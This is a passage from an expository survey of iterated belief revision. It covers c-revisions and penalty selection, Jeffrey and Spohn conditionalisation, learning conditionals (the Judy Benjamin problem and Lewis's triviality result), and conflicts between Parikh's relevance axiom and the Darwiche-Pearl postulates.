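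CR8 is incompatible with CR2. Suppose the agent in state N looks again and sees that the animal is red. Its state should not change under CR2, because it already believed this. But it should now accept "if it is not a bird, it is red" under CR8, because it did not accept the opposite. An agent therefore has to choose between ignoring a repeated observation and using it to fill gaps in its conditional beliefs.

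### Which penalty?

For c-revisions, the conflict between CR2 and CR8 is a choice between two penalties. When the agent in state N sees the colour again, the smallest possible penalty is 0, which leaves the agent in state N. A penalty of 1 makes the red non-bird more plausible than the other non-bird. Both penalties give c-revisions, and the principle of conditional preservation does not favour either.

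This illustrates a general objection to c-revision. The inequalities set only a lower limit on the penalties, so infinitely many values satisfy them and "c-revision" names a large family of operators. In the bunk-bed case, the choice of penalty has no immediate effect, since every value from 2 upwards gives the same order. But the size of the penalty still determines how firmly the parent accepts the new conditional, and so how easily later news can overturn it. In Sezgin's example with eight worlds, raising the penalty from 4 to 5 changes the order.

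Always choosing the smallest values isn't obviously right either. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* considers an agent with no opinions that learns three conditionals, which we can take to be about a party:

- if Anna comes, Boris comes;
- if Boris comes, Carla comes;
- if Anna comes, Carla comes.

The agent would accept the last of these because of the other two, so its penalty can be 0 while theirs are 1. But if the agent then learns that Anna is coming without Boris, it has no belief about whether Carla is coming, even though it learned directly that Carla comes if Anna does. Setting all three penalties to 1 solves this, because the worlds in which Anna comes without Boris then have rank 1 if Carla comes and rank 2 if she doesn't. The paper therefore recommends that every penalty be greater than 0.

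The reply to the objection is to add a *selection strategy*, a function that assigns particular penalties to each combination of a ranking function and a set of new conditionals. This makes the operator definite, and one can then lay down postulates for strategies. Sezgin discusses two. One requires the strategy to choose minimal penalties, meaning that none could be smaller unless another were larger. The other requires it to choose the same penalties whenever two problems lead to the same inequalities, so that irrelevant differences between the problems don't affect the choice. For a single conditional that the agent does not yet accept, the minimal penalty is κ(A and B) − κ(A and not-B) + 1.

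In November 2025, Kern-Isberner and colleagues looked for a principle that would link the penalties across all of an agent's revisions. They started from a condition that Chandler and Booth had used to characterise natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. The condition sets aside the most plausible worlds in which the news is true. For any other two worlds, how they compare in plausibility after a revision should depend only on how they compared before and on whether the news is true in each. The obvious way to adapt this to ranking functions is to replace the comparison with the distance between the two worlds' ranks.

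For c-revisions this condition is very strict. For a given ranking function, the penalty must be the same for every sentence the agent might learn, and higher than the rank of any world. The result is a form of lexicographic revision. If the condition must also hold between agents with different ranking functions, no finite penalty is high enough, so learning a sentence would permanently rule out every world in which it is false.

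Kern-Isberner and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, which measures each world's rank from the best world in its own group. They prove that, for a single conditional, a selection strategy satisfies it if and only if there is a constant c, at least 1, such that the penalty is always

η = κ(A and B) − κ(A and not-B) + c.

This leaves one number to choose, once and for all. After the revision, the gap between the best refuting world and the best confirming world is exactly c, whatever the agent believed before, so the agent accepts every piece of news with the same firmness. Friedman and Halpern asked why the firmness should always be the same in Darwiche and Pearl's operator, and the question applies here too.

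The formula also has a problem when the news confirms what the agent already believes. Suppose an agent believes to degree 5 that the woman it has met is smart, and a reliable source says that she is. With c = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0 − 5 + 1 = −4, which would lower the agent's belief to degree 1. Penalties must be at least 0, but for any finite c the formula gives a negative penalty in some cases. If the agent uses a penalty of 0 instead, it keeps its belief at degree 5, but c no longer describes all its revisions.

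## Does the same problem arise for degrees of belief?

The arithmetic of ranking functions resembles that of probabilities, and the difficulty of choosing penalties has a counterpart in probability theory. There, an agent's degree of belief in a sentence is a number from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of all possible worlds add up to 1. A conditional probability,

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

does the work of a conditional belief, because it measures how strongly the agent would believe B on learning A and nothing else. The standard rules for learning a plain fact preserve conditional probabilities in much the same way as C1 to C4 preserve conditional beliefs. There is no agreed rule for learning a conditional.

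### Learning a plain fact

An agent that becomes certain of A updates by *conditioning*. It gives probability 0 to every world in which A is false, and divides the probability of every other world by P(A) so that the total is 1 again. Dividing these probabilities by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so every probability conditional on A stays the same.

Evidence often falls short of certainty. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without being sure. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. It starts from a partition, a set of sentences of which exactly one is true, and assumes that the evidence fixes a new probability λ for each. The agent then rescales the worlds in each cell of the partition:

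P'(w) = λᵢ × P(w | Eᵢ), for every world w in the cell Eᵢ.

Probabilities conditional on each cell of the partition do not change. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) calls this assumption rigidity. Conditioning is the special case in which one cell receives probability 1.

Suppose we think the woman who seems smart and rich is smart with probability 0.7 and, independently, rich with probability 0.8.

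| World | Before | Certain that she is not smart | "Not smart" rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart, rich | 0.56 | 0 | 0.16 |
| smart, poor | 0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |
| not smart, rich | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| not smart, poor | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

She is rich with probability 0.8 in every column. If the evidence turns out to be wrong and "smart" goes back to 0.7, Jeffrey's rule takes us from the last column back to our original probabilities. An agent that conditioned cannot go back, because a world with probability 0 stays at 0 under either rule.

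With the partition {A, not-A}, Jeffrey's rule preserves the probability ratios among the A-worlds and among the not-A-worlds, just as C1 and C2 respectively preserve the order within each group. If the evidence raises the probability of A, every A-world becomes more probable relative to every not-A-world, which is more than C3 and C4 require. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, justify their postulates on the grounds that they are sound relative to a qualitative version of probabilistic conditioning.

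Ranks make the connection closer. Choose a very small number ε and let a world of rank n have a probability of about εⁿ. In a sum of such numbers the largest one dominates, so the probability of a sentence is about that of its most plausible world, and dividing probabilities amounts to subtracting ranks. Jeffrey's rule then turns into the rule that Huber, in *Belief Revision II* (2013), calls Spohn conditionalisation. The evidence assigns each cell a new rank nᵢ, at least one of them 0, and

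κ'(w) = κ(w) − κ(Eᵢ) + nᵢ, for every world w in Eᵢ.

Darwiche and Pearl's operator is the case in which A gets rank 0 and not-A gets one more than its old rank.

Aravanis (2025), in *Darwiche and Pearl's Iterated Belief Revision*, proves that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates are too permissive to capture this rule. Natural revision, for example, satisfies C1 to C4, but shifting all the red worlds by one amount and all the others by another cannot produce its result for the red bird.

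Conditioning also fails in a case the AGM postulates were meant to cover, because P(B | A) is undefined when P(A) is 0. One remedy is to take conditional probabilities as basic and define them even for conditions of probability 0. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) shows that conditioning then satisfies versions of all but one of the AGM postulates. But on learning E, the agent discards its probabilities conditional on events that are not part of E, so it has none to use if a later report contradicts E.

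Some philosophers object to rigidity. In the thermometer example, suppose that "the thermometer works" and "it is freezing" are independent at first. Conditioning on "it is freezing" keeps them independent, so later learning that the thermometer is broken will not make the agent any less confident that it is freezing. Jonathan Weisberg rejected conditioning because of cases like this. Brian Miller replies that conditioning is only one part of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, argues that Jeffrey's rule itself prevents later learning from undercutting earlier evidence, and proposes a replacement. Independence had a similar problem with the same example, and a similar remedy seems natural here, namely representing the reliability of the source explicitly.

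### Can an agent condition on a conditional?

Conditioning needs a sentence that is true or false in each world. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no such sentence for A ⇒ B has a probability that always equals P(B | A). Suppose P(A ⇒ B) = P(B | A) holds for an agent's probabilities and still holds after the agent conditions on any plain fact. Let A be compatible with both B and not-B.

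1. After the agent conditions on B, the probability of B given A is 1, so A ⇒ B has probability 1.
2. After it conditions on not-B, the probability of B given A is 0, so A ⇒ B has probability 0.
3. The agent's present probability for A ⇒ B is the average of these, weighted by P(B) and P(not-B). That average is P(B).

So P(B | A) = P(B), and A would have to be irrelevant to B for any choice of A and B. Like Gärdenfors's theorem, the proof treats a conditional as an ordinary sentence and assumes that it meets the same test before and after the agent learns a plain fact. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (Flaminio, 2025) studies how conditionals relate to a wider class of updating methods, in which both the conditional and the update depend on how close worlds are to one another.

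Most authors avoid the problem by treating a learned conditional as a constraint. After learning "if A, then B with probability q", the agent's new probability for B given A must be q. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, point out that if q is 1, the constraint is equivalent to giving "A and not-B" probability 0. They argue that the agent has then learned exactly the material conditional and should condition on it. The inspector who hears "if it was the cook or the gardener, it was the gardener" then permanently rules out the cook.

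Conditioning on A ⊃ B always makes A less probable, unless the agent was already certain of A or of A ⊃ B. Douven and Romeijn (2009) object with the example of Sarah, who hopes to have drinks with her sister at a hotel at sunset. Her sister tells her that if it rains tomorrow, they cannot have the drinks. Suppose Sarah thought rain 40 per cent likely, and 25 per cent likely to spoil the plan if it came. Conditioning on the material conditional cuts her probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, which is far too optimistic.

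Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns that something, such as a wedding party, would prevent them from sitting indoors. This fact has nothing to do with the weather, and it already implies the conditional. Conditioning on both leaves her probability of rain at 0.4. The reply is convincing in Sarah's case, but it means that the conditional alone does not determine what she should believe.

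### Judy Benjamin

The best-known test for conditionals that are less than certain comes from Bas van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Private Judy Benjamin and her patrol are lost during war games, in an area divided between their own Blue army and the opposing Red army. Each army's territory contains a headquarters area and a second company area, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. An officer then tells the patrol by radio that he does not know whether they are in Red territory, but that if they are, the probability is 3/4 that they are in the headquarters area. The problem is to determine how likely Judy should now think it is that she is in Blue territory.

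The message distinguishes three cells: Red headquarters, Red second company and Blue. It gives Judy no reason to change any probability conditional on one of these cells, so she could apply Jeffrey's rule if she knew the cells' new probabilities. But the message fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two Red cells.

One proposal leaves the probability of the antecedent unchanged. Richard Bradley called this *Adams conditioning*, after Ernest Adams, who connected the acceptability of conditionals with conditional probability. Under this rule, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, and Judy divides the other half in the ratio 3 to 1.

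A rival proposal is to choose the new probabilities P' that satisfy the constraint and have the smallest *relative entropy*, also called cross-entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence, with respect to the old ones:

the sum over all cells of P'(cell) × log(P'(cell) / P(cell)).

This quantity is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the new probabilities depart from the old. Let b be the new probability of Blue and r = 1 − b that of Red. The two Red cells have probabilities 3r/4 and r/4, and the sum simplifies to

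b log(2b) + r log(2r) + kr, where k = ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2), which is about 0.131.

The first two terms have their smallest sum, 0, when Blue and Red both stay at 1/2. The last term measures the change in the odds inside Red, and it is proportional to the probability of Red. Making Red slightly less probable therefore lowers the last term by more than it raises the sum of the first two. The total is smallest when b/r = eᵏ, about 1.14.

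| Area | Before | Adams conditioning | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5327 |
| Red headquarters | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3505 |
| Red second company | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1168 |

### Should Blue become more likely?

Van Fraassen, who had been sympathetic to minimising relative entropy, found the result troubling. The officer said nothing about whether Judy was in Red territory, but she becomes more confident that she is safe. If he had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, her probability of being in Blue territory would have risen to about 0.58. She seems to be indulging in wishful thinking, and to do so more the closer she might be to the enemy's headquarters.

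Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that when van Fraassen informally polled audiences, they overwhelmingly said 1/2. Grove and Halpern also argue that the probability of Blue rises whenever the officer announces uneven odds. If Judy knew she was about to hear some uneven odds, she could therefore raise the probability of Blue before the radio came on.

Defenders of the method can point out that it agrees with conditioning and with Jeffrey's rule wherever those apply. Peter Williams gave van Fraassen a stronger reply. As the announced probability approaches 1, minimising relative entropy moves the probability of Blue towards 2/3. In the limit, Judy is certain that she is not in the Red second company area, and conditioning on that also gives 2/3. If the probability of Blue stayed at 1/2 until then, it would have to jump to 2/3 when the announced probability reached 1.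 Van Fraassen thought this might be the start of a justification for the method.

Grove and Halpern answer by treating the message as a fact about headquarters' beliefs. Judy conditions on it in a larger space made up of all the probability distributions that headquarters might assign to the four areas. They assume that she initially spreads her belief evenly over these distributions, that headquarters would always have sent a message of this form, and that she trusts it enough to adopt the average of the opinions it might hold. Headquarters' opinion about Blue is then independent of its opinion about where she would be within Red, so her probability of being in Blue stays at 1/2 for every announced value, including 1. They interpret an announced 1 as meaning only that headquarters' probability is extremely close to 1, which is different from the fact that Judy is not in the Red second company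 area.

Their answer shows that 1/2 is compatible with conditioning, though the result depends on their assumptions about headquarters. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that if we do not know the process that generates such messages, Bayes' rule in a larger space puts essentially no constraint on how we respond to them. The larger space therefore cannot settle the dispute for someone who knows nothing about how the officer chooses his words.

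The idea of staying close to one's old probabilities does not settle it either. Van Fraassen and two colleagues found in 1986 that other measures of closeness agree with Jeffrey's rule but disagree about Judy. Eva and colleagues show that there are infinitely many. Their formulas give these values for Blue:

| Quantity to minimise | Blue |
|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
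| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 |

Inverse relative entropy swaps the old and new probabilities in the formula. Minimising it gives the same answer as Adams conditioning, and Eva and colleagues defend it on grounds of accuracy. Suppose an agent's inaccuracy is −log P'(w) if w is the actual world. Then, of the options that obey the officer's constraint, leaving Blue at 1/2 gives Judy the lowest expected inaccuracy by her old probabilities. They prove that no other measure in their family both agrees with Jeffrey's rule and minimises expected inaccuracy by a reasonable standard, one on which agents expect their own probabilities to do best. They concede that the argument is less persuasive to someone who prefers another measure of inaccuracy.

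Their view has the jump that Williams warns against, because they still recommend conditioning on the material conditional when the announced probability is exactly 1. The probability of blue is 1/2 when the announced probability is 0.999 and 2/3 when it is 1. They defend the difference by arguing that only a conditional that is certain rules out any worlds.

*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, by Huisman, concludes instead that the rational response to such news is a family of probability functions rather than a single one.

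### The origin of conditional preservation

Under van Fraassen's general solution for minimum relative entropy, Judy multiplies her old probabilities by 1 for Blue, about 1.316 for Red headquarters, and about 0.439 for the Red second company area, then rescales them by a common constant so that they add up to 1. The conditional does not apply in Blue, Red headquarters confirms it, and the Red second company area refutes it.

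Kern-Isberner (1998), in *Characterizing the principle of minimum cross-entropy within a conditional-logical framework*, made this pattern the basis of a theory. When an agent learns several conditionals at once, it multiplies the probability of each world by a common constant, by one factor for every conditional the world confirms, and by another for every conditional the world refutes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the formula for ranking functions in the previous section. Her principle of conditional preservation was thus originally about probabilities. It required the product of the worlds' probabilities to change by the same factor in matching collections of worlds.

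She proved that minimising relative entropy is the only method that satisfies four axioms, of which conditional preservation is one. The others are:

- **Functional concept.** The factors for each conditional depend in a uniform way on its old and new probabilities.
- **Logical coherence.** Learning some of the conditionals first and then the whole set has the same result as learning the whole set at once.
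- **Representation invariance.** Equivalent sets of conditionals have the same effect.

Conditional preservation alone would not settle Judy's case. Adams conditioning also satisfies it, with the factors 1, 1.5 and 0.5. So do a rule that only lowers the weight of the refuting area, which gives Blue a probability of 0.6, and a rule that only raises the weight of the confirming area, which gives Blue 1/3. What Judy should think about Blue depends on where the worlds in which A is false belong, the same question on which Liberatore disagreed with Chandler and Booth.

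Williams's point about the limiting case is close to a demand for representation invariance. "If Red, then certainly headquarters" and "certainly not Red second company" place the same constraint on Judy's new probabilities, provided that Red keeps some probability. Anyone who sets the probability of Blue at 1/2 after one and 2/3 after the other treats them as different information.

When Kern-Isberner moved to ranking functions in *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation*, she kept conditional preservation but did not require the other three axioms, so many c-revisions are possible, whereas minimum relative entropy gives a single answer. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl had already adapted the entropy method to ranks in 1993 as system Z\*. It adds up penalties as c-revision does, and gives the same penalties in the penguin example.

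### What else does a conditional convey?

Adams conditioning never changes the probability of the antecedent, but in some cases that probability should change. Eva and colleagues describe a scientist, Lena, who is confident that an experiment will have a certain result. A colleague tells her that one of her hypotheses makes this result likely, contrary to what she had calculated. She should now find the hypothesis more probable. If she had been confident that the result would not occur, she should find it less probable.

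They therefore add a step in which the agent interprets the conditional before updating. If its consequent was more likely than not, the antecedent must become more probable, and if the consequent was less likely than not, less probable. If the consequent's probability was exactly 1/2, as in Judy's case, the antecedent's probability does not change. The agent then minimises inverse relative entropy under both constraints.

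This works for Lena, but the trouble with Sarah returns. Suppose her sister says that if it rains, they will *almost* certainly have no drinks at the hotel. Sarah had thought the plan unlikely to fail, so under this strategy she would lower the probability of rain. Lena's hypothesis gains or loses support through what it predicts, but rain is a cause of the cancelled drinks and gets no such support from them. An agent cannot tell from the probabilities of the antecedent and the consequent which kind of case she is in.

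Other recent work tries to keep conditioning by giving conditionals truth conditions to which Lewis's proof does not apply. McNamara (2024) uses an idea that van Fraassen published in 1976, which involves an endless series of worlds drawn at random according to the agent's probabilities. The first is the actual world, and A ⇒ B is true if B is true in the first world of the series where A is true. The probability of A ⇒ B is then P(B | A). Learning B does not make the conditional certain, because if A is false in the actual world, the conditional's truth depends on a later world, where B may be false. Lewis's proof therefore fails at its first step.

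For Judy, "if Red, then headquarters" starts with probability 1/2 whether she is in Blue or in Red, since in Blue the later draws decide it. Raising it to 3/4 by Jeffrey's rule leaves Blue at 1/2 and gives the same probabilities as Adams conditioning. Blue also stays at 1/2 if she becomes certain of the conditional, but it rises to 2/3 if she learns only the material conditional, that she is not in the Red second company area. On this account, becoming certain of the conditional therefore differs from becoming certain of the material conditional. Eva and colleagues deny this.

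Many philosophers care about keeping conditioning because of Lewis's argument that an agent who updates in any other way can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In 2022, Justin Khoo proposed a rule for learning conditionals that allows departures from conditioning. *Learning conditionals* defends conditioning against Khoo's rule, arguing that the norms for assertion and belief can achieve a similar effect. McNamara and Zhang argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that the intuitive judgements about learned conditionals may not expose anyone to a Dutch book, even though they seem to conflict with conditioning.

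## Should news about one subject disturb conditional beliefs about another?

Judy Benjamin and Sarah received news that linked two matters, such as rain and drinks. A more basic requirement is that news about one subject should not change beliefs about an unrelated one, but the AGM postulates do not guarantee this. Kern-Isberner and Brewka point out in *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision* (2017) that these postulates allow news about a football team to change an agent's beliefs about how penguins breed. Amnesic revision changes unrelated beliefs whenever the news contradicts an old belief.

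### Parikh's axiom

In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed an extra postulate to exclude such changes. It uses vocabulary to decide whether two subjects are unrelated:

Suppose an agent believes exactly what follows from two sentences, X and Y, taken together, and X and Y have no basic sentences in common. If the news uses only basic sentences from X, then the agent's beliefs that use none of X's basic sentences stay the same.

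Peppas and others later distinguished this weak reading from a strong one, which also requires that the change to the agent's beliefs about X not depend on Y. The weak reading is enough for what follows.

Suppose an agent believes that an animal is a red bird. The agent's belief set consists of the consequences of "bird" and "red", which share no basic sentence, so the axiom requires the agent to keep believing "red" after learning that the animal is not a bird. In terms of worlds, a world where the animal is red but not a bird differs from the red-bird world only in whether the animal is a bird, while a world where it is neither also differs in whether it is red. The axiom requires the world with fewer differences to be more plausible.

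| World | Differs from the red bird in | State R | State N | Dalal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, red | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird, not red | colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not a bird, red | kind | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| not a bird, not red | kind and colour | 3 | 2 | 2 |

State R satisfies the axiom, but state N does not, because its two non-bird worlds tie. The last column shows the operator Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988. This operator ranks each world by the number of basic sentences on which it differs from the nearest world compatible with the agent's beliefs, and it always satisfies the axiom.

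### The conflict with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates

*Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, 2008) proved that Parikh's axiom conflicts with each of C1 to C4, using one belief set in a language with three basic sentences. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) extended the result to every belief set that splits into two subjects, in any finite language.

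Their proof needs only four worlds, and state R can supply them. An agent in this state learns one of three things:

- it is not a red bird;
- it is a bird and it is not red;
- it is a bird or it is red, but not both.

In each case it comes to believe that the animal is a bird and not red. This belief set again splits into kind and colour. If the agent then learns that the animal is not a bird, Parikh's axiom therefore requires it to go on believing "not red". The Darwiche-Pearl postulates forbid this:

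- **C1.** "Not a bird" entails "not a red bird", so after the first piece of news the agent must conclude what it would have concluded without it. In state R, that is "red".
- **C2.** "Not a bird" contradicts "a bird and not red", so the agent must again conclude "red".
- **C3.** On learning only that the animal is not a bird, the agent would conclude that it is red, and so that exactly one of "bird" and "red" is true. If it learned this last sentence first, it must still believe it after learning "not a bird", so it must conclude "red".
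- **C4.** In the same case, the agent must not come to reject the first report, so it must not conclude "not red".

Each of the four postulates alone conflicts with Parikh's axiom. For each of C1, C3 and C4, by the theorem, every belief set of this kind has at least one epistemic state that leads to the conflict. For C2, every epistemic state does, because the axiom ensures that the agent would at first have kept "red" on learning "not a bird". C2 also conflicts with the axiom for belief sets that leave at least two basic sentences entirely open.

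The Independence postulate entails C3 and C4, so it conflicts with the axiom too. Darwiche and Pearl's operator, which applies Spohn's rule to revision, satisfies C1 to C4 and therefore violates the axiom. Every c-revision by a single sentence also satisfies C1 to C4 and violates the axiom.

Dalal's operator violates C2 by reordering worlds in which the news is false. When an agent that believes "red bird" learns "a bird and not red", the operator counts the differences again from the new belief. The non-bird that is not red moves from rank 2 to rank 1, and the red non-bird moves from 1 to 2. C2 forbids this exchange because the news is false in both worlds. Operators that generalise Dalal's by making some basic sentences more resistant to change than others also conflict with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. The 2019 paper describes this as a major drawback, because Dalal's operator and its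 generalisations are simple and, unlike several other popular operators, satisfy all the AGM postulates. But Dalal's operator computes its ordering from the belief set alone, and the case of Tom and Liv showed that no such operator can satisfy C2.

### Why the conflict arises

Parikh's axiom uses an agent's belief set to determine whether the agent sees a connection between two subjects, which is unreliable. If only one world is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the belief set splits into as many subjects as there are basic sentences, whatever the agent's reasons for those beliefs. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it. When they hear that the party will oppose the subsidy, the axiom requires both to keep their belief about her vote. This is right for Abe but wrong for Bob, who believes that she votes with her party.

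The agent that learns "not a red bird" is like Bob. It concludes that the animal is not red only because it prefers to keep believing "bird". When it has to give up "bird", it loses its reason for believing "not red", so C1 gives the sensible answer. Parikh's axiom treats the two beliefs as unrelated, although "not red" depends on "bird".

The right answer is less clear if the agent learned "a bird and not red", because it depends on whether the sentence stands for one report or two, as with the adder and the multiplier.

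Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) conclude in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* that iteration and relevance, two fundamental aspects of revision, are in deep conflict. The examples support the milder conclusion that the belief set doesn't contain enough information to show what is relevant to what.

### Splitting the epistemic state

Kern-Isberner and Brewka had already moved the idea of splitting from belief sets to epistemic states. A ranking function splits over two subjects if the rank of every world is the sum of a rank for each subject:

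κ(w) = κ₁(what w says about subject 1) + κ₂(what w says about subject 2).

State R splits in this way. "Bird" has rank 0 and "not a bird" 2, while "red" has rank 0 and "not red" 1, and their sums give the four worlds ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. State N does not split, because its last world would need rank 3.

Their axiom applies when the old ranking function splits and the news is a set with one sentence about each subject:

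κ \* {A₁, A₂} = (κ₁ \* A₁) + (κ₂ \* A₂).

The agent can revise its ranks for each subject separately and then add them up. Kern-Isberner and Brewka prove that this works for every c-revision, as long as it uses the same penalties for the parts as for the whole. Whether a world gets the penalty for violating A₁ depends only on what is true of subject 1 in that world, so the new ranks are still sums of the ranks for each subject. The ranks for subject 2 cancel out of the inequality that sets the smallest penalty.

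The next table shows why this axiom is compatible with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. It gives the ranks after three c-revisions of state R with the smallest penalties.

| World | State R | After "not a red bird" | After "a bird and not red" | After "a bird" and "not red" as two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird, not red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not a bird, red | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
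| not a bird, not red | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All three revisions lead to the same belief set, but only the last column splits into kind and colour. In the first two columns, a single sentence links the subjects, so the axiom imposes no condition on the next revision. If the agent then learns "not a bird" there, it concludes "red", as C1 and C2 require. In the last column it keeps "not red", and C2 does not apply because the agent learned a set of two sentences.

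The axiom allows an agent already in state N to lose the belief "red" on learning "not a bird", but it rules out the step that led to N. Once the agent has learned "bird", its state splits, meaning that the order of two worlds that differ only in colour is the same whatever the kind of animal. Natural revision by "red" then takes the agent to state N, which does not split. Restrained and lexicographic revision both produce orderings that split.

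Orderings without numbers can split in this sense, but their parts don't determine the whole. If the agent ranks "bird" above "not a bird" and "red" above "not red", the red non-bird may still rank above the bird that isn't red, below it, or level with it. With numerical ranks, adding the parts together would settle the order. Kern-Isberner and Brewka show that an operator on orderings without numbers may therefore revise each part correctly and still produce a whole that no longer splits. It may also produce a whole that splits, but into different parts from those the agent would get by revising each part separately.

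They also work through a larger example, with four basic sentences and so sixteen worlds. The subjects are a, b together with c, and d, and three short lists contain all the information:

| Subject | Ranks before | News | Smallest penalty | Ranks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a 0, not-a 2 | not-a | 3 | a 1, not-a 0 |
| b and c | both 3, only b 1, only c 0, neither 2 | b and c | 4 | both 0, only b 2, only c 1, neither 3 |
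| d | d 1, not-d 0 | d | 2 | d 0, not-d 1 |

The agent at first believes a, c, not-b and not-d, and the news overturns all of these except c. If it later learns that d is false after all, it keeps the rest of the news. An agent that received the same news as one long conjunction would return to all its original beliefs. The first agent also has only eight ranks to revise instead of sixteen. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) gives this reduction as a general reason to respect splitting.

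The same paper deals with states that split only after one transforms the worlds. Bob's state could be one of these, because he treats "the party supports the subsidy" and "Ms Smith votes with her party" as separate matters, although the second is not a basic sentence of the language.

### Revising case by case

Separate vocabularies do not help when news concerns the same things in different situations. Sezgin gives the example of a party invitation that promises a barbecue if the weather is fine and pasta if it rains. Both conditionals are about weather and food, but no possible world satisfies both conditions. Sezgin, Kern-Isberner and Christoph Beierle proposed that an agent should be able to revise its beliefs within each case separately, which they call the kinematics principle.

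Let E₁ to Eₙ be cases of which exactly one is true. Let Δ be a set of new conditionals, and Δᵢ those whose antecedents entail Eᵢ. The antecedent of every new conditional must entail one of the cases. The agent may also learn a sentence S, which says that the true case is among certain ones. Write κ | E for the ranking function that contains only the worlds in E, with κ(E) subtracted from their ranks. The principle is then

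(κ \* (Δ and S)) | Eᵢ = (κ | Eᵢ) \* Δᵢ.

So if the agent revises by everything it has learned and then looks only at the worlds in one case, their ranks are the same as if it had revised that case using only the conditionals about that case. Conditionals about other cases and news about which case is likely make no difference.

This principle has a counterpart in John Shore and Rodney Johnson's work on minimum relative entropy, as does Kern-Isberner and Brewka's axiom. The kinematics principle also extends the rigidity assumption behind Jeffrey's rule.

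Suppose a guest expects fine weather and pasta, and has no idea what the host would serve if it rained. The guest learns both conditionals and, in the last column, also hears a forecast of rain. In the second and third columns of ranks, each kind of weather is a separate case.

| World | Before | Within its case, before | Within its case, after | Both conditionals | Both conditionals and the forecast |
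|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine, barbecue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fine, pasta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| rain, barbecue | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| rain, pasta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the fine case, pasta refutes the new conditional and needs a penalty of 2. In the rainy case, barbecue needs a penalty of only 1. These penalties stay the same when the guest revises all four worlds at once, because each conditional applies in only one of the two cases. The forecast adds 2 to both fine worlds, so the gap between them doesn't change. In both of the last two columns, barbecue is one degree more plausible than pasta if the weather is fine, and pasta is one degree more plausible than barbecue if it rains.

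Sezgin proves that c-revisions satisfy the principle if the selection strategy chooses equal penalties wherever parts of two problems lead to the same inequalities. If the agent considers only the worlds where a conditional's antecedent is true, learning the conditional amounts to learning its consequent. In the worlds where it is fine, for example, learning "if it is fine, there will be a barbecue" amounts to learning "there will be a barbecue".

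The principle is useful only if the conditionals fall into separate cases. Sezgin's algorithm finds the finest division by merging any antecedents that could be true together. For the train passenger who learned that strikes and snow both cause delays, the algorithm puts both conditionals into one case, "strike or snow", because a strike and snow can happen together. The only other case is no strike and no snow, about which the passenger has learned nothing.

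The principle also doesn't determine how news about the cases affects their relative plausibility. Before the invitation, the guest disbelieved in rain to degree 2. After learning the two conditionals, with no forecast, the guest disbelieves in it only to degree 1. Neither conditional specifies how likely rain is. The disbelief weakens because the revision penalizes fine weather with pasta, which the guest had thought most plausible.

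### Irrelevant alternatives

The effect of news on two worlds can also depend on other worlds. In social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a group's choice between x and y not depend on what the members think of z. Chandler and Booth's condition on natural, restrained and lexicographic revision applies the same idea to all worlds except the most plausible ones in which the news is true.

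Kern-Isberner and colleagues, who adapted this condition to ranking functions, also compare it with the principle of conditional preservation. If the news is true in two worlds or false in both, conditional preservation keeps the difference between their ranks fixed, so the condition holds. Conditional preservation is stricter in such cases because it also covers the most plausible worlds, which natural revision moves separately from the rest.

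If the news is true in only one of the two worlds, conditional preservation does not determine the new gap. In one of the paper's examples, two agents both rank a world v three degrees above a world w. Each learns a sentence that is true in v and false in w, but the first agent had disbelieved its sentence to degree 1 and the second to degree 2. The smallest penalties are therefore 2 and 3, which widen the gaps to 5 and 6. The gaps differ because of other worlds, the most plausible ones in which each agent's news was true.

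The strict form of the condition removes this dependence by using one penalty for all news, higher than the rank of any world. But it fits badly with splitting. If an agent's ranks are sums over two subjects, such as birds and the weather, its highest rank depends on both. The penalty for news about birds would then have to grow with the agent's highest rank for the weather, so no finite penalty chosen from the ranks for birds alone would be large enough for every agent.

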